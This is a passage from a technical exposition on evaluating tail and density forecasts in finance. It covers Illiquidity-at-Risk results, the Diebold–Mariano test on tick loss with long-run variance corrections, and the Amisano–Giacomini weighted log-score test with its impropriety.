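*Illiquidity at Risk* (Lacava and Santucci de Magistris, 2026) applies the right-tail test to market illiquidity, measured by the realized Amihud. This is a day's volatility (computed from five-minute returns) divided by trading volume, and it is high when small trades move prices a lot. Illiquidity-at-Risk is the level that the realized Amihud should exceed with probability p, so it is a right-tail quantile forecast.

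They use p = 1%, 5% and 10%. In their formula, the cut-off is the illiquidity threshold itself, but the scores compared with it are in normal units. The text refers to quantiles of the normal distribution, so the cut-offs for repeating the test should be 2.33, 1.64 and 1.28.

The data are 4,216 days of the S&P 500 from January 2005 to October 2021, and the last six years also serve as an out-of-sample period. Seven models have no jumps and model illiquidity either as normally distributed or as a forecast mean multiplied by a gamma-distributed shock. Six others include jumps, which are sudden bursts modelled by multiplying in another random factor. The test rejected all seven models without jumps at the 5% level, in both periods and at every cut-off. The table shows how many of the six jump models passed.

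| Illiquidity measure and period | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized Amihud, full sample | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Realized Amihud, out of sample | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jump-robust measure, full sample | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Jump-robust measure, out of sample | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The second row matters most, because the full-sample results are in-sample. The highest out-of-sample p-value at 1% is 0.046, for the basic gamma model, which has no jumps, and no jump model exceeds 0.017. Yet Lacava and Santucci de Magistris conclude that jumps are essential for accurate coverage, and cite the jump models' higher out-of-sample p-values, particularly at 1%.

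They attribute the failures to news. A major announcement can move prices sharply with little trading, which inflates the ratio even though the market is no harder to trade in. The jump-robust measure removes such price moves from the numerator, and most jump models then pass while the others still fail. This supports modeling illiquidity jumps, but in the jump-robust measure rather than the original ratio. An investor who has to trade on announcement days still faces the price moves that the new measure leaves out. The out-of-sample passes at p = 1% also rest on only about 15 expected exceedances.

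### Rank, clustering and shape

The test assesses each model on its own, so it does not rank them. In the same out-of-sample period, Lacava and Santucci de Magistris found that a single jump model had a lower average loss than all the others when forecasting the next day's illiquidity, yet the tail test rejected that model at all three cut-offs. According to Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, censored normal likelihoods favor the forecast with more probability in the tail, so one should not use them to rank two forecasts either.

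The test also doesn't measure the timing of exceedances. The censored likelihood has no autocorrelation parameter, so 12 exceedances in one month give the same statistic as one a month for a year. This matters for illiquidity because, out of sample, exceedances were more likely after days with a high VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. A correct forecast would have taken the VIX into account. To address this, Gordy and McNeil check whether a day's tail result is related to how extreme the PITs of the preceding days were, measured by |2u − 1| for a PIT of u.

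The third limitation is that the test only measures whether a shifted and rescaled normal tail would fit better than the standard one. The statistic depends on the exceedances only through their number, sum and sum of squares. Two samples that agree on these three figures get the same result, even if one has a smooth tail and the other has a cluster just past the cut-off and a few extreme outliers. The test can reject a forecast when the true tail has some other shape, as in the t-distribution example, but it doesn't identify that shape.

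### Tail calibration

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a diagnostic that does not rely on the normal shape and assesses separately how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t and by how much. The occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes above t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. It should be close to 1, and a higher value means the forecasts understate the risk.

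For severity, they take each outcome y above t and compute its excess PIT,

(F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)),

which locates the outcome within the forecast's own tail. For the log-normal volatility forecast with a threshold of 24.6, an outcome of 27 has an excess PIT of (0.975 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.5, exactly the middle of the forecast tail. These values should be uniform on (0,1). A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold in the limit as t rises toward the highest possible outcome.

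Both are needed, as an example from Allen and colleagues shows. A forecaster draws each day's scale from the correct long-run distribution of scales, independently of that day's true scale. The occurrence ratio is then right at every threshold. But extreme outcomes mostly come on days when the true scale is large, and the forecaster does not know which days those are, so the outcomes tend to exceed the threshold by more than the forecasts predict.

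A fixed threshold t, such as a volatility of 40, selects days that are extreme in absolute terms, whereas the Berkowitz cut-off selects days that are extreme relative to that day's forecast, which can happen in a quiet market. If t is instead set to each day's 95% quantile forecast, the diagnostic uses the same exceedances as the censored test. The occurrence ratio is then 12/12.5 = 0.96 in both invented samples, but sample B has four excess PITs above 0.9 and sample A has one, compared with an average of 1.2 under a correct forecast.

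Like the Berkowitz test, the basic diagnostic can fail to detect that a forecaster has ignored relevant information. In a simulation with a million observations, a forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution passed. Allen and colleagues detected the problem by sorting the observations into three groups by the variable the forecaster had ignored and repeating the check in each group. With real data, one could sort by the VIX, though each group would have even fewer exceedances.

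The diagnostic consists of plots and ratios and has no critical value. Allen and colleagues note that one could build a formal test on the uniformity of the excess PITs, but they do not develop this test in depth.

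## How does the Diebold–Mariano test compare two quantile forecasts?

Unlike the Berkowitz test, the Diebold–Mariano test can rank two quantile forecasts when applied to their tick losses. In the first version of their paper, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (1991), Diebold and Mariano already allowed losses that are neither quadratic nor symmetric, so tick loss qualifies.

### The tick-loss differential

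Suppose forecaster A puts the 90% quantile of volatility at 20 and forecaster B puts it at 24. The loss differential is A's loss minus B's, so it is positive when B has the lower loss.

| Outcome | Loss of A (forecast 20) | Loss of B (forecast 24) | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 22 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 36.0 | 32.4 | 3.6 |

The lower forecast gains 0.4 on an ordinary day and loses 3.6 when the outcome exceeds both forecasts. If no outcome falls between 20 and 24, and a share p of outcomes exceeds both, the average differential is

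−0.4(1 − p) + 3.6p = 4p − 0.4,

which is zero at p = 10%. At that rate 20 and 24 are both correct 90% quantiles, because volatility stays below each of them 90% of the time. If exceedances are rarer, A has the lower average loss, and if they are more common, B does.

Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, splits the differential into a part known in advance and a part that depends on the outcome. For the right tail,

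d = (1 − τ)(q_A − q_B) + [(y − q_A)₊ − (y − q_B)₊],

where q_A and q_B are the two forecasts, and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The first term is −0.4 in the example. The bracket is zero unless the outcome exceeds the lower forecast, and it cannot be larger than the gap between the forecasts, here 4. An outcome of 60 therefore counts no more than an outcome of 30. This protects the comparison from a single enormous outcome, and the differential can have infinite variance only if the gap between the forecasts does.

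### The test statistic

With n dates, an average differential d̄ and an estimate σ̂² of the long-run variance, the statistic is

DM = √n · d̄ / σ̂.

Under equal predictive ability, the DM statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples, so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Diebold points out that DM is also the t-statistic from regressing the loss differential on a constant, with a standard error that allows for autocorrelation. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) recommends reporting two one-sided p-values instead, because they show which forecast is better.

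Suppose the forecasts stay at 20 and 24 for 250 days, and 40 outcomes exceed both while none falls in between. The average differential is 0.24 in B's favor, and its daily standard deviation is 1.47. If the differentials are not autocorrelated, DM = 0.24/(1.47/√250) = 2.59, with a p-value of 0.01.

Exceedances of a constant volatility forecast tend to cluster, however, so the differentials are correlated. The usual estimator of the long-run variance is that of Newey and West,

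σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/M) γ̂ₖ, with k running from 1 to M − 1,

where γ̂ₖ is the sample covariance of differentials k days apart. A common rule sets the bandwidth M to 4(n/100)^(2/9), rounded up, which gives 5 for 250 days. If the autocorrelations are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at the first three lags and zero after that, then

σ̂² = γ̂₀[1 + 2(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1)] = 1.8γ̂₀.

DM falls to 1.93 and the p-value rises to 0.054, so the test no longer rejects. With equal weights on the three lags, the multiplier would be 2.2 instead of 1.8. The declining weights keep the estimate from being negative, but they understate positive autocorrelation.

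Diebold and Mariano originally recommended equal weights on h − 1 lags for forecasts made h periods ahead, because the errors of optimal forecasts are uncorrelated beyond lag h − 1. This means using no lags for one-day forecasts. Lerch and colleagues note that including lags up to n^(1/4) tends to give larger variance estimates and smaller test statistics. Including these lags seems safer for tail forecasts even at a one-day horizon, since the null of equal predictive ability does not require either forecast to be optimal.

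### What the test assumes

Diebold makes all assumptions directly about the differential. Its mean must be the same on every date, its covariances must depend only on the distance between dates, and its variance must be positive and finite. Diebold presents these conditions as sufficient for the normal limit, but the dependence must also fade fast enough for the central limit theorem to hold. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, state such a condition explicitly. They let the distribution of the data change over time but require the differential to have at least four finite moments.

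The individual losses need not be stationary. If both forecasters' losses share a component that drifts, it cancels in the difference. With tick loss, the outcome cancels exactly on days when it exceeds both forecasts, so the differential depends only on the gap between them. But the gap often widens in a crisis, and the differential grows with it. Diebold advises plotting the differential, examining its autocorrelations and testing it for trends and breaks. Averaging over calm and turbulent periods can also hide a change in which forecast is better. Conditional tests are designed to detect such changes.

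### Small samples and long horizons

The critical value of 1.96 treats σ̂ as if it were the true long-run standard deviation. In small samples it is noisy and usually too low. One cause is purely algebraic. The deviations from a sample mean add up to zero, so in every sample

γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + γ̂₂ + … + γ̂ₙ₋₁) = 0.

The more lags an equally weighted estimate includes, the closer it gets to this zero total, and on the way it can turn negative.

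In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n]

and taking critical values from a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 75 forecasts made 12 periods ahead, the factor is 0.85. For 250 one-day forecasts it is 0.998, which makes no practical difference.

The correction does not help when the variance estimate is negative. In simulations of forecasts six periods ahead, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that about 20% of estimates were negative with 16 forecasts and more than 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, so that the test automatically rejects. In the simulations, this raised the size of a nominal 10% test to almost 50% in the worst cases. Treating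 a negative estimate as a failure to reject kept the size to about 16% or less.

Coroneo and Iacone instead derive critical values that allow for the noise in σ̂, an approach called fixed-smoothing asymptotics. One version keeps the Newey–West estimator but treats the bandwidth as a fixed share b = M/n of the sample. The 5% two-sided critical value is then

1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

With 128 observations and M = 5, the critical value is 2.08. The other version of the test estimates the long-run variance from the m slowest cycles in the differential and uses a t-distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which gives a critical value of 2.18 when m = 6. In both versions, stronger smoothing improves size but reduces power.

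In *ForeComp*, Shin and Schor (2026) compared the methods on 75 simulated forecasts whose loss differentials were correlated well beyond the forecast horizon. The table shows how often each method rejected a true null at a nominal 5% level.

| Method | One period ahead | 12 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 16.0% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Newey–West, small bandwidth, normal critical value | 5.9% | 12.7% |
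| Newey–West, large bandwidth, normal critical value | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Newey–West, large bandwidth, fixed-b critical value | 4.4% | 5.2% |

The large bandwidth, 1.3√n rounded up, must be used with its own critical value. The choice of bandwidth can change the result. Shin and Schor tested whether 40 quarterly forecasts of US output growth from a survey of professionals beat a no-change forecast. With the small bandwidth, the statistic was 2.24, which exceeds the critical value of 1.96. With the large bandwidth, it was almost the same, 2.26, but fell short of the critical value of 2.64. In the volatility example, the large bandwidth is 21, which gives DM = 1.78, below the critical value of 2.21.

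For one-step forecasts, Harvey and colleagues recommend the 1997 correction, which had good size and more power in small samples than the version based on slow cycles. For longer horizons, they recommend the slow-cycle version. These simulations all used squared-error loss. Far in the tail, a tick-loss differential is nearly constant on most days and jumps on a few. Coelho finds that when these jumps are very rare, the usual small-sample corrections do not fix the test, but a bootstrap version largely does.

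### What counts as equal?

Diebold insists that the test compares forecasts, not models. The forecasts may come from a survey, market prices or a vendor who keeps the model secret. Many researchers still use the test to compare models they have estimated themselves, and equal predictive ability can then mean two different things.

Kenneth West's 1996 theory compares the models at their population parameters, the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White, in 2006, compared the forecasts as actually produced, with parameters estimated from a finite window. For example, suppose outcomes are independent and standard normal, so the true 90% quantile is 1.28. One forecaster uses the 90% quantile of the last 250 days, and the other always forecasts c. With unlimited data the first forecaster would report 1.28, so West's null holds only if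 c = 1.28. But with 250 days the sample quantile has a standard deviation of about 0.11, which adds as much expected tick loss as a constant error of 0.11. The Giacomini–White null therefore holds if c is about 1.17 or 1.39, and at c = 1.28 the constant forecast has strictly lower expected loss.

As with the Berkowitz test, a bank that has to use the forecasts should test them as issued, which here means testing the Giacomini–White null. The bank can then also use the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic. Under West's null, the standard error generally has to account for the effect of parameter estimation. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, describe two cases in which this effect vanishes: when the evaluation sample is very short compared with the estimation sample, and when the same loss function is used for estimation and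 evaluation. A quantile regression that minimizes tick loss meets the second condition, but a GARCH model fitted by maximum likelihood does not.

Corradi and colleagues also report an objection by Yinchu Zhu and Allan Timmermann, who showed in 2020 that the Giacomini–White null can hold with a rolling window only under restrictive conditions. The objection applies to the stricter, conditional form of the null, which requires the expected losses to be equal on every date given what is known at the time. In the example above, the sample quantile will be close to 1.28 on some days and far from it on others, so on almost any given day one of the two forecasts is better than the other. They can still be equally good on average, which is all the basic Diebold–Mariano test requires.

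### Should the test compare models at all?

Diebold argues that researchers should use the full sample to determine which model is closer to the truth. The standard methods, such as likelihood-ratio tests and the Akaike and Schwarz information criteria, use all the data and penalize extra parameters. Splitting the sample discards information and gives the researcher another choice to tinker with, the split date. Diebold still considers out-of-sample comparisons useful for learning when and why a model forecast well in the past.

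Hansen and Timmermann, in *Comment*, reply that trying many models is much less likely to produce a spurious result in an out-of-sample test than in an in-sample one. Suppose the true model has no predictors and a researcher adds k useless ones. In their setup, with error variance 1, the extra predictors reduce the sum of squared errors by k on average in the estimation sample but raise it by k on average in a new sample. They calculate the margin by which a single model with four useless predictors beats the true model 5% of the time in-sample. To have the same 5% chance of reaching that margin out of sample, a researcher would have to try all 4,845 four-predictor models from a pool of 20 predictors.

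They concede that this protection depends on using standard critical values, and that searching over split dates can raise a 5% rejection rate above 20%. Their argument is strongest for large models chosen after a long search. It does not answer Diebold's point about power when there are only two models, both fixed in advance. The dispute matters less for quantile forecasts from banks and vendors, because full-sample methods need a model that the evaluator can estimate.

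### Nested and overlapping models

Suppose model 1 forecasts a volatility quantile from past volatility, and model 2 adds the VIX. Model 1 is nested in model 2, because setting the VIX coefficient to zero turns model 2 into model 1. If the VIX has no predictive value, the two forecasts converge as the estimates improve. The loss differential then approaches zero on every date, and so do the numerator and denominator of the statistic. The same happens with overlapping models, which share some predictors but each have others of their own, if only the shared predictors matter.

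What the ratio does then depends on the details. Corradi and colleagues show that with a Newey–West variance the denominator shrinks more slowly than the numerator, so the statistic goes to zero and the test almost never rejects. Their remedy is to add a little random noise:

DM* = [√n · d̄ + η · √n · ē] / √(σ̂² + η² · s²),

where ē is the average of n independent standard normal draws, s² is the average of their squares, and η is a small number that shrinks as the sample grows. When the models truly differ, the noise becomes negligible. When they coincide, the noise dominates and makes the statistic standard normal. The method extends to tick loss, but the choice of η is then ad hoc.

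With this remedy, if the models coincide, 5% of researchers with the same data will reject the null only because of the random numbers they drew. Researchers can require a rejection with each of three independent sets of draws, but then the test hardly ever rejects when the models overlap.

For squared error, Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, adjust for the estimation noise in the larger model. If the smaller model is true, the larger one should forecast worse, because it estimates parameters whose true value is zero. They remove this expected difference in squared error before testing. A rejection then supports the extra predictor, but it does not show that the larger model's forecasts were more accurate. For someone who needs a VaR forecast, the unadjusted losses are the relevant comparison. Nested models do not cause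 degeneracy under the Giacomini–White null, because estimation noise never disappears with a finite window.

### Several quantiles at once

Separate tests at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels can disagree, and reporting only the most favorable one inflates the size. It is better to choose weights in advance, sum the weighted tick losses on each date and run a single test on the difference between the two forecasts' sums. The interval score, a standard measure for interval forecasts, is such a weighted sum. For a 90% interval, it equals 20 times the sum of the tick losses at the 5% and 95% quantiles.

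For a density forecast, one can average over all levels. The result is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ L_τ(q(τ), y) dτ = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where L_τ is the tick loss at level τ, the first integral runs over τ from 0 to 1 and the second over all x. The second form measures the distance between the forecast distribution function and a step at the outcome. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, with lower values better in this form, and it can replace tick loss in the Diebold–Mariano test.

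Averaging tick loss across quantile levels, as the CRPS does, can reverse the ranking at a single level. In the earlier comparison of two wrong forecasts of a standard normal outcome, the forecast with a mean of 1 had the lower tick loss at the 95% level, but its expected CRPS is higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.66 for the forecast with a standard deviation of 2. The true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.56.

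The CRPS is a poor measure of tail accuracy because tick losses are small at extreme levels. For a correct standard normal forecast, the expected tick loss is 0.40 at the median and 0.027 at the 99% quantile. All levels above 95% together contribute only 1% of the expected CRPS. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan therefore proposed multiplying the tick loss at each level by a weight, such as τ² for the right tail, before integrating. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, object that such weights still treat errors in both directions alike. They propose a proper score that can penalize a density more heavily for putting too much probability on low values than on high ones. This suits volatility, where underestimates are the dangerous errors. They also adapt the Diebold–Mariano test to this score.

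### Many forecasts

Ten equally good forecasts make 45 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce more than two false rejections on average. The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, controls the overall error rate. Bauer uses the Diebold–Mariano test to compare VaR and ES forecasts from two models, and the model confidence set when there are more than two.

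The procedure starts with all the forecasts and tests whether they have equal expected loss. One version of the test uses the largest absolute Diebold–Mariano statistic among all pairs and gets its critical value by bootstrapping blocks of dates. If the test rejects, the user removes the forecast with the worst standardized average loss and repeats the test on the rest. The forecasts that remain when the test stops rejecting form the set. At a 5% level, the set contains the best forecast with probability at least about 95% in large samples.

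A large set mainly indicates noisy data. A user who must still pick one forecast can reasonably choose the one with the lowest average loss, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. In *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, Costantini and Kunst (2020) simulated the common practice of choosing a more complex model only if a test finds it significantly better. Requiring significance helped in some small samples, but in many cases choosing the model with the lower past loss gave the best forecasts.

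## How does the Amisano–Giacomini test compare two density forecasts?

The Amisano–Giacomini test compares two density forecasts by their log scores. It averages the difference in log score over all dates and checks whether the average is too far from zero to be due to chance. The user can give extra weight to one part of the distribution.

### From log scores to a test statistic

Let f_A and f_B be two forecast densities for the same date. The difference in log score,

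d = log f_A(y) − log f_B(y),

is positive when forecast A gave the outcome y the higher density. A positive value therefore favors A, whereas a positive loss differential favors B. If g is the true density, adding and subtracting log g(y) gives

E[d] = E[log g(y) − log f_B(y)] − E[log g(y) − log f_A(y)].

The two terms are the Kullback–Leibler distances of B and A from the truth, so the expected difference measures how much closer A is. As Bao and colleagues point out, g cancels, so the forecasts can be compared even though g is unknown.

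The comparison can also show that the climatological forecaster is worse than the ideal one, even though its PITs look perfect when the daily mean is independent over time. The daily difference in log score averages 0.35 in the ideal forecaster's favor, with a standard deviation of 0.71. After only 50 days, a test on the average difference would typically give a statistic of about 3.5.

Amisano and Giacomini multiply each difference by a weight w(x), where

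x = (y − m)/s

is the outcome standardized with the mean m and standard deviation s of the data in the estimation window. With n dates, the statistic is

t = √n · d̄_w / σ̂,

where d̄_w is the average weighted difference and σ̂² estimates its long-run variance. The large-sample critical values are those of the Diebold–Mariano test: at the 5% level, a t above 1.96 favors A and a t below −1.96 favors B.

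With constant weights, the Amisano–Giacomini test is the Diebold–Mariano test with the negative log score as the loss, except that the sign is reversed. Mitchell and Hall therefore call the log-score comparison a direct generalization of the tests for point forecasts. The Amisano–Giacomini test also extends Quang Vuong's 1989 likelihood-ratio test of whether two models are equally close to the truth. Vuong's test uses the data the models were fitted to, while the Amisano–Giacomini test works out of sample and on time series.

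### The four weights

Besides constant weights, there are four usual choices, built from the standard normal density φ and distribution function Φ.

| Emphasis | w(x) | x = −2 | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | φ(x) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Both tails | 1 − φ(x)/φ(0) | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Right tail | Φ(x) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Left tail | 1 − Φ(x) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Only relative weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles both the average and its standard error. The right-tail weight favors the tail only mildly, since an outcome at the center gets half as much weight as the most extreme outcome in the right tail. If outcomes are normal, the top 5% receive 9.8% of the total weight, compared with 5% in an unweighted test.

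The both-tails weight puts more emphasis on the far right than the right-tail weight does, because it nearly ignores the center. It gives 14.7% of its total weight to the top 5% of outcomes and the same share to the bottom 5%.

The right-tail and left-tail weights add up to one at every x, so the two weighted averages add up to the unweighted average. A forecast that does better on both weighted averages must therefore also do better overall.

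The standardization affects which days count as extreme, because the weight depends on how an outcome compares with the estimation window, not with that day's forecast as in the Berkowitz tail test. If a volatility crisis follows a long calm period, nearly every crisis day has a large x and a weight close to one. The test then gives almost no extra weight to the days that were extreme by the standards of the crisis.

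A weighted log score can also favor a wrong density over the true one, so newer work such as *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* instead censors the density outside the region of interest.

### A worked comparison

Forecast A is the log-normal volatility forecast with a median of 15 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the logarithm. Forecast B has the same median but a standard deviation of 0.45. The table compares the forecasts on five days, with log volatility standardized by its mean and standard deviation in the estimation window, assumed to be log 15 and 0.3.

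| Volatility | Log score of A | Log score of B | Difference | Right-tail weight | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2.48 | −2.73 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 14 | −2.38 | −2.77 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 15 | −2.42 | −2.83 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 18 | −2.79 | −3.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 30 | −5.79 | −4.71 | −1.08 | 0.99 | −1.07 |
| Average | | | 0.05 | | −0.09 |

Forecast A scores better on the four ordinary days because it is narrower, and B scores better on the day when volatility doubles. A has the better unweighted average score, but B has the better weighted average.

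Five days are far too few for a test. If the same five values each occurred 50 times in random order over 250 days, the unweighted statistic would be about 1.5 and the weighted one about −2.7. Only the weighted test would reject equal accuracy, in favor of B. Even in the weighted test, the ordinary days together cancel 60% of B's gain on the extreme day.

Because the weights can change the verdict, users should choose them before seeing the results.

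### What the test assumes

The test's main condition is that forecasters estimate their models on a window of limited length, such as the latest 360 months, however long the evaluation continues. A rolling window meets this condition, unlike an expanding one. The null hypothesis is then that of Giacomini and White, which concerns the forecasts as issued.

This condition makes the test usable for many kinds of forecast. Giacomini's 2002 working paper covered only non-nested parametric models. Amisano and Giacomini's 2005 working paper also allows semiparametric, nonparametric and Bayesian forecasts, as well as nested models, which cause no degeneracy under this null. The calculation uses only the two densities at the outcome, so the method of estimation matters little to it. The test can even compare two ways of estimating the same model, although with unlimited data they might give identical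 densities.

The data may also be heterogeneous, meaning their distribution can change over time. Inflation data, for instance, may combine periods with different means and volatility. But the average score difference can hide a change in which forecast is better, as with the Diebold–Mariano test on tick loss. González-Rivera and Sun (2017), in *Density forecast evaluation in unstable environments*, make this criticism of the original application, which they say cannot directly address the instabilities that other researchers had found in the same relationship.

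### The original applications

That application concerned US inflation. Amisano and Giacomini compared two versions of the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. In the linear version, as González-Rivera and Sun write it,

Δπₜ = α + β₁Δπₜ₋₁ + β₂Δπₜ₋₂ + β₁₂Δπₜ₋₁₂ + γuₜ₋₁ + σεₜ,

where πₜ is annual inflation in month t, Δ denotes the change from the previous month, u is the unemployment rate and ε is a standard normal shock. In the other version, a Markov-switching model, the parameters jump between two sets of values according to a hidden state. The forecaster does not know next month's state, so the forecast density is a mixture of two normal densities and can be skewed or fat-tailed.

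Amisano and Giacomini estimated each model once by maximum likelihood and once by Bayesian methods, which gave four forecasts. The monthly data ran from January 1958 to July 2004, with the first 360 months used for estimation and the remaining 199 for evaluation. They concluded that the Markov-switching model estimated by maximum likelihood gave the best density forecasts.

González-Rivera and Sun later extended the data to January 2012 and evaluated both models with absolute tests designed to detect instability. They rejected the linear model, partly because of its errors on large changes in inflation, but did not reject the Markov-switching model. These results support the original ranking of the two models over a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis.

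Their estimates for a simpler switching model, in which the coefficients on past inflation stay fixed, suggest one reason for its advantage. The variance of the shock was 0.20 in one state and 0.04 in the other, and the estimated switching probabilities implied that the economy was in the volatile state about 20% of the time. A forecaster who always used the average variance, 0.072, would have an expected log score about 0.13 lower per month than one who knew the state. Real forecasters have to infer the state, so they can gain only part of this. However, González-Rivera and Sun rejected a model in which only the variance switched, because of its errors at the extremes.

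In 2002, Giacomini applied the test to daily S&P 500 returns, comparing density forecasts from GARCH models with different shock distributions. The log score suits this comparison because such models can give nearly the same volatility forecasts but different probabilities of extreme returns. Giacomini developed both large-sample and bootstrap versions of the test, and used simulations to study the size and power of the unweighted large-sample version.

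### The log score and nearly impossible outcomes

The log score measures density at the outcome in proportional terms, so halving that density always lowers the score by log 2, or about 0.69, whether the density falls from 0.08 to 0.04 or from 0.0008 to 0.0004. The penalty grows without limit as the density approaches zero.

In the worked comparison, a volatility of 80 would give a log score difference of −8.2, because B's density there is about 3,800 times A's. One such day would cancel A's gains from 20 days with a volatility of 15. Tick loss reacts much less, because the difference in tick loss can't exceed the gap between the two quantile forecasts.

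A single huge miss can erase a forecast's significant lead in average score, but it does not make the other forecast significantly better. Suppose A outscores B by an average of 0.1 a day over 249 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 and no autocorrelation. The test statistic is 3.2, which is significant. If A then trails by 20 on the next day, the statistic falls to 0.2, and if A trails by 100, it falls to −0.7. As the miss grows, it dominates both the average difference and its standard error, so the statistic approaches −1, which is not significant.

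If the forecast density at the outcome is exactly zero, the log score is minus infinity and the statistic is undefined. This can easily happen with a histogram of past returns, which gives no probability to returns outside their range. A forecaster can guard against it by mixing in 1% of a very wide density. On any day, the mixture's log score is then at most 4.6 (log 100) below the wide density's and at most 0.01 below the original forecast's.

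Whether such severity is a fault depends on how the forecast is used. A bank has good reason to penalize a model that treats a volatility of 80 as practically impossible. But the size of the penalty depends on the density far out in the tail, where the forecaster had little or no data and relied mostly on the assumed distribution. It seems sensible to list the largest daily differences next to the test result, so that readers can see whether a few days account for it.

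### The case for other scores

Hua and Manzan make two other criticisms of the log score in *Forecasting the Return Distribution Using High-Frequency Volatility Measures*. The first is that it depends only on the density at the exact outcome, so probability placed nearby earns no credit. Suppose volatility turns out to be 27 and two forecasts gave that value the same density, but the first put most of its remaining probability between 24 and 30 and the second put most of it between 10 and 15. Both get the same log score that day, although the first was much closer to the outcome.

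This objection is strongest in short samples. If outcomes often fall near 27, over many days some will land at 25 or 29, where the first forecast has a high density and the second a low one. The first forecast then gets a better log score on those days. The log score is also proper, even though it ignores the probability a forecast places near the outcome.

Their second criticism is that one cannot easily focus the log score on a particular area, such as a tail. This is harder to answer because of the problems with weighting. Hua and Manzan therefore also use tick loss at many quantile levels, the integral of tick losses weighted by level, and the interval score. They compute the same t-statistic for each of these as for the log score.

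Quantile-based scores are also more practical when a model forecasts quantiles directly, as theirs does. To compute a log score, Hua and Manzan had to reconstruct the density from neighboring quantile forecasts,

f ≈ (τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁)/(q(τᵢ) − q(τᵢ₋₁)).

This ratio becomes very large when two neighboring quantiles are nearly equal, and it gives no density beyond the outermost quantiles. Tick loss avoids both problems.

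Hua and Manzan compared the scores on S&P 500 futures, using 2,419 forecasts from January 2000 to September 2009 and a rolling window of 2,463 days. On the log score, a GARCH model that resampled its own past shocks significantly beat versions with normal and t-distributed shocks at horizons of one, two and five days. On the weighted quantile scores, this advantage came from the right tail, where resampling was significantly better, while the three versions were about equally accurate in the left tail. The better log score would therefore have had little value for a risk manager who holds the index and cares only about losses.

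Models using volatility measured from five-minute prices also beat the best GARCH benchmark one day ahead on both the log score and the weighted quantile scores. That benchmark was GJR, in which negative returns raise volatility more than positive ones. EGARCH, which has a similar asymmetry, beat GJR one day ahead on the log score but not on the weighted quantile scores.

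## Why can a tail-weighted likelihood favour a wrong forecast, and what replaces it?

The Amisano–Giacomini test focuses on a tail by multiplying each day's log score by a weight w(y). The log score is proper, but the weighted log score w(y) log f(y) generally is not, so a forecaster who knows the true density can improve the expected score by reporting a different density. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) raise this objection in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*.

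### The best forecast is a wrong one

Let g be the true density and c = ∫ w(y)g(y) dy the average weight. The reweighted density h(y) = w(y)g(y)/c integrates to one, and the expected weighted log score of a forecast f is

∫ g(y) w(y) log f(y) dy = c ∫ h(y) log f(y) dy.

The integral on the right is the expected ordinary log score of f when the outcomes come from h. Because the log score is proper, the integral is highest at f = h. The forecast that scores best is therefore proportional to w·g, and it differs from g unless the weight is constant.

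Suppose the truth is standard normal and the weight is the right-tail weight Φ(y). Then c = ½ and h = 2φΦ, which is the density of the larger of two independent standard normal draws. Each day, the weighted score of h exceeds that of the truth by Φ(y) log(2Φ(y)). Since u = Φ(y) is uniform on (0,1), the average advantage is

∫ u log(2u) du = (log 2)/2 − ¼ ≈ 0.097,

with u running from 0 to 1. The daily standard deviation is about 0.27, so the expected test statistic grows like 0.36√n and passes 1.96 after about 30 independent observations. More data only strengthens the evidence for the wrong density. Without weights, the truth wins by 1 − log 2, or about 0.31 per observation. With the left-tail weight it wins by 0.40, which more than offsets its loss of 0.097 in the right tail.

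In the volatility example, suppose the true distribution is the log-normal with a median of 15. The winning density has a median of 17.7, and its 95% quantile is 27.0 instead of the true 24.6. It gives volatility above 24.6 a probability of 9.8%, almost twice the true 5%.

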